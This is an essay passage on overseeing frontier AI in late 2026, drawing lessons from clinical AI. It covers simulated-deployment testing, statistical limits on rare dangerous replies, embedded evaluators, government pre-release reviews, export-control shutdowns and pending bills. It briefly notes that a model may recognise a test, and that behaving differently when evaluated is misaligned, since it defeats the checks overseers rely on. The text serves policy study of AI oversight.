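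One remedy resembles a hospital's silent run. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with earlier models, removing the users' identities and having a new model write the next reply. Researchers then check the replies, which no user sees. Because the conversations come from real use, they cover situations testers might not think of, and a model may find them harder to recognise as a test. But the method doesn't show what the user would have done next. It is also harder to apply to agents, because researchers may have to reconstruct the files and accounts the agent could have changed.

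Rare dangers are hard to rule out even with realistic tests. If researchers check *n* replies and find none that is dangerous, the highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence is about:

p = 3 / n

If none of 10,000 test replies is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that gives 100 million replies a day would produce 30,000 dangerous ones. Even this limit is valid only if the test conversations resemble future ones and the model behaves the same way in both.

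Frontier AI also gives overseers less time to learn. METR estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The Michigan results appeared three years after the Epic model was released. If METR's trend continued for that long, task length would double about ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase.

These differences limit what regulators of frontier models can copy from medicine, because they cannot assume a fixed product, a short list of outcomes to count, or enough time for a five-year study. They also make the failures in clinical AI more worrying, because hospitals took years to find some faults even with simple models, patient records and deaths they could count. Frontier models get far more scrutiny than hospital alerts did, so outsiders may find their conspicuous faults sooner. Learning gradually from mistakes is still reasonable for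 uses such as drafting a letter, where people can notice and reverse them, but it is a poor plan for abilities that could cause mass deaths the first time someone misuses them.

### Oversight in December 2026

Independent tests, access to data, outcomes named in advance and the power to stop a system's use all carry over from medicine to more capable AI, because they don't depend on how the system works. US oversight of frontier developers includes parts of each.

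| Practice | Clinical AI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Mostly by universities and hospitals, after sale | By evaluators inside some companies, with the companies' agreement |
| Access to data | Hospitals hold their own patients' records | The developer controls most of the evidence |
| Outcomes named in advance | In registered trials, which few devices have had | Mostly in policies that developers write for themselves |
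| Power to stop use | Hospitals can switch a system off, and the FDA can act against devices | The government has used export controls, but no dedicated law exists |

Evaluators now work inside two leading AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). These evaluators can examine a model before its release, whereas the Michigan researchers tested a product already on sale.

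The evaluators depend on the developer for evidence, whereas the Michigan team could use its own hospital's records of who developed sepsis. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims relied on the companies' own tests or on assessors they had chosen. The new agreements give outside evaluators much better access, but the companies still choose the evaluators.

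Government access before release is voluntary, at least formally. An executive order in June called for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). A month later, Hess still found it unclear how the reviews would work and whether they were truly voluntary (2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The White House has rejected formal licensing, and its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled it out (PYMNTS, 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for such an approval system in October (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

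The government can nonetheless stop a model quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the government took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department did this through export controls. That was far faster than anything that happened to the Epic Sepsis Model, but developers can't learn from export controls which test results would keep a model on the market.

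Congress is considering such rules. OpenAI has asked for mandatory tests before release, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. None was law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to FDA regulation because it would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

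*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate policy plan, proposes that government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. Developers would then know in advance what they had to show, much as investigators in a registered trial do. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, and at the pace METR measured, the length of task that models can complete would double five times in that period.
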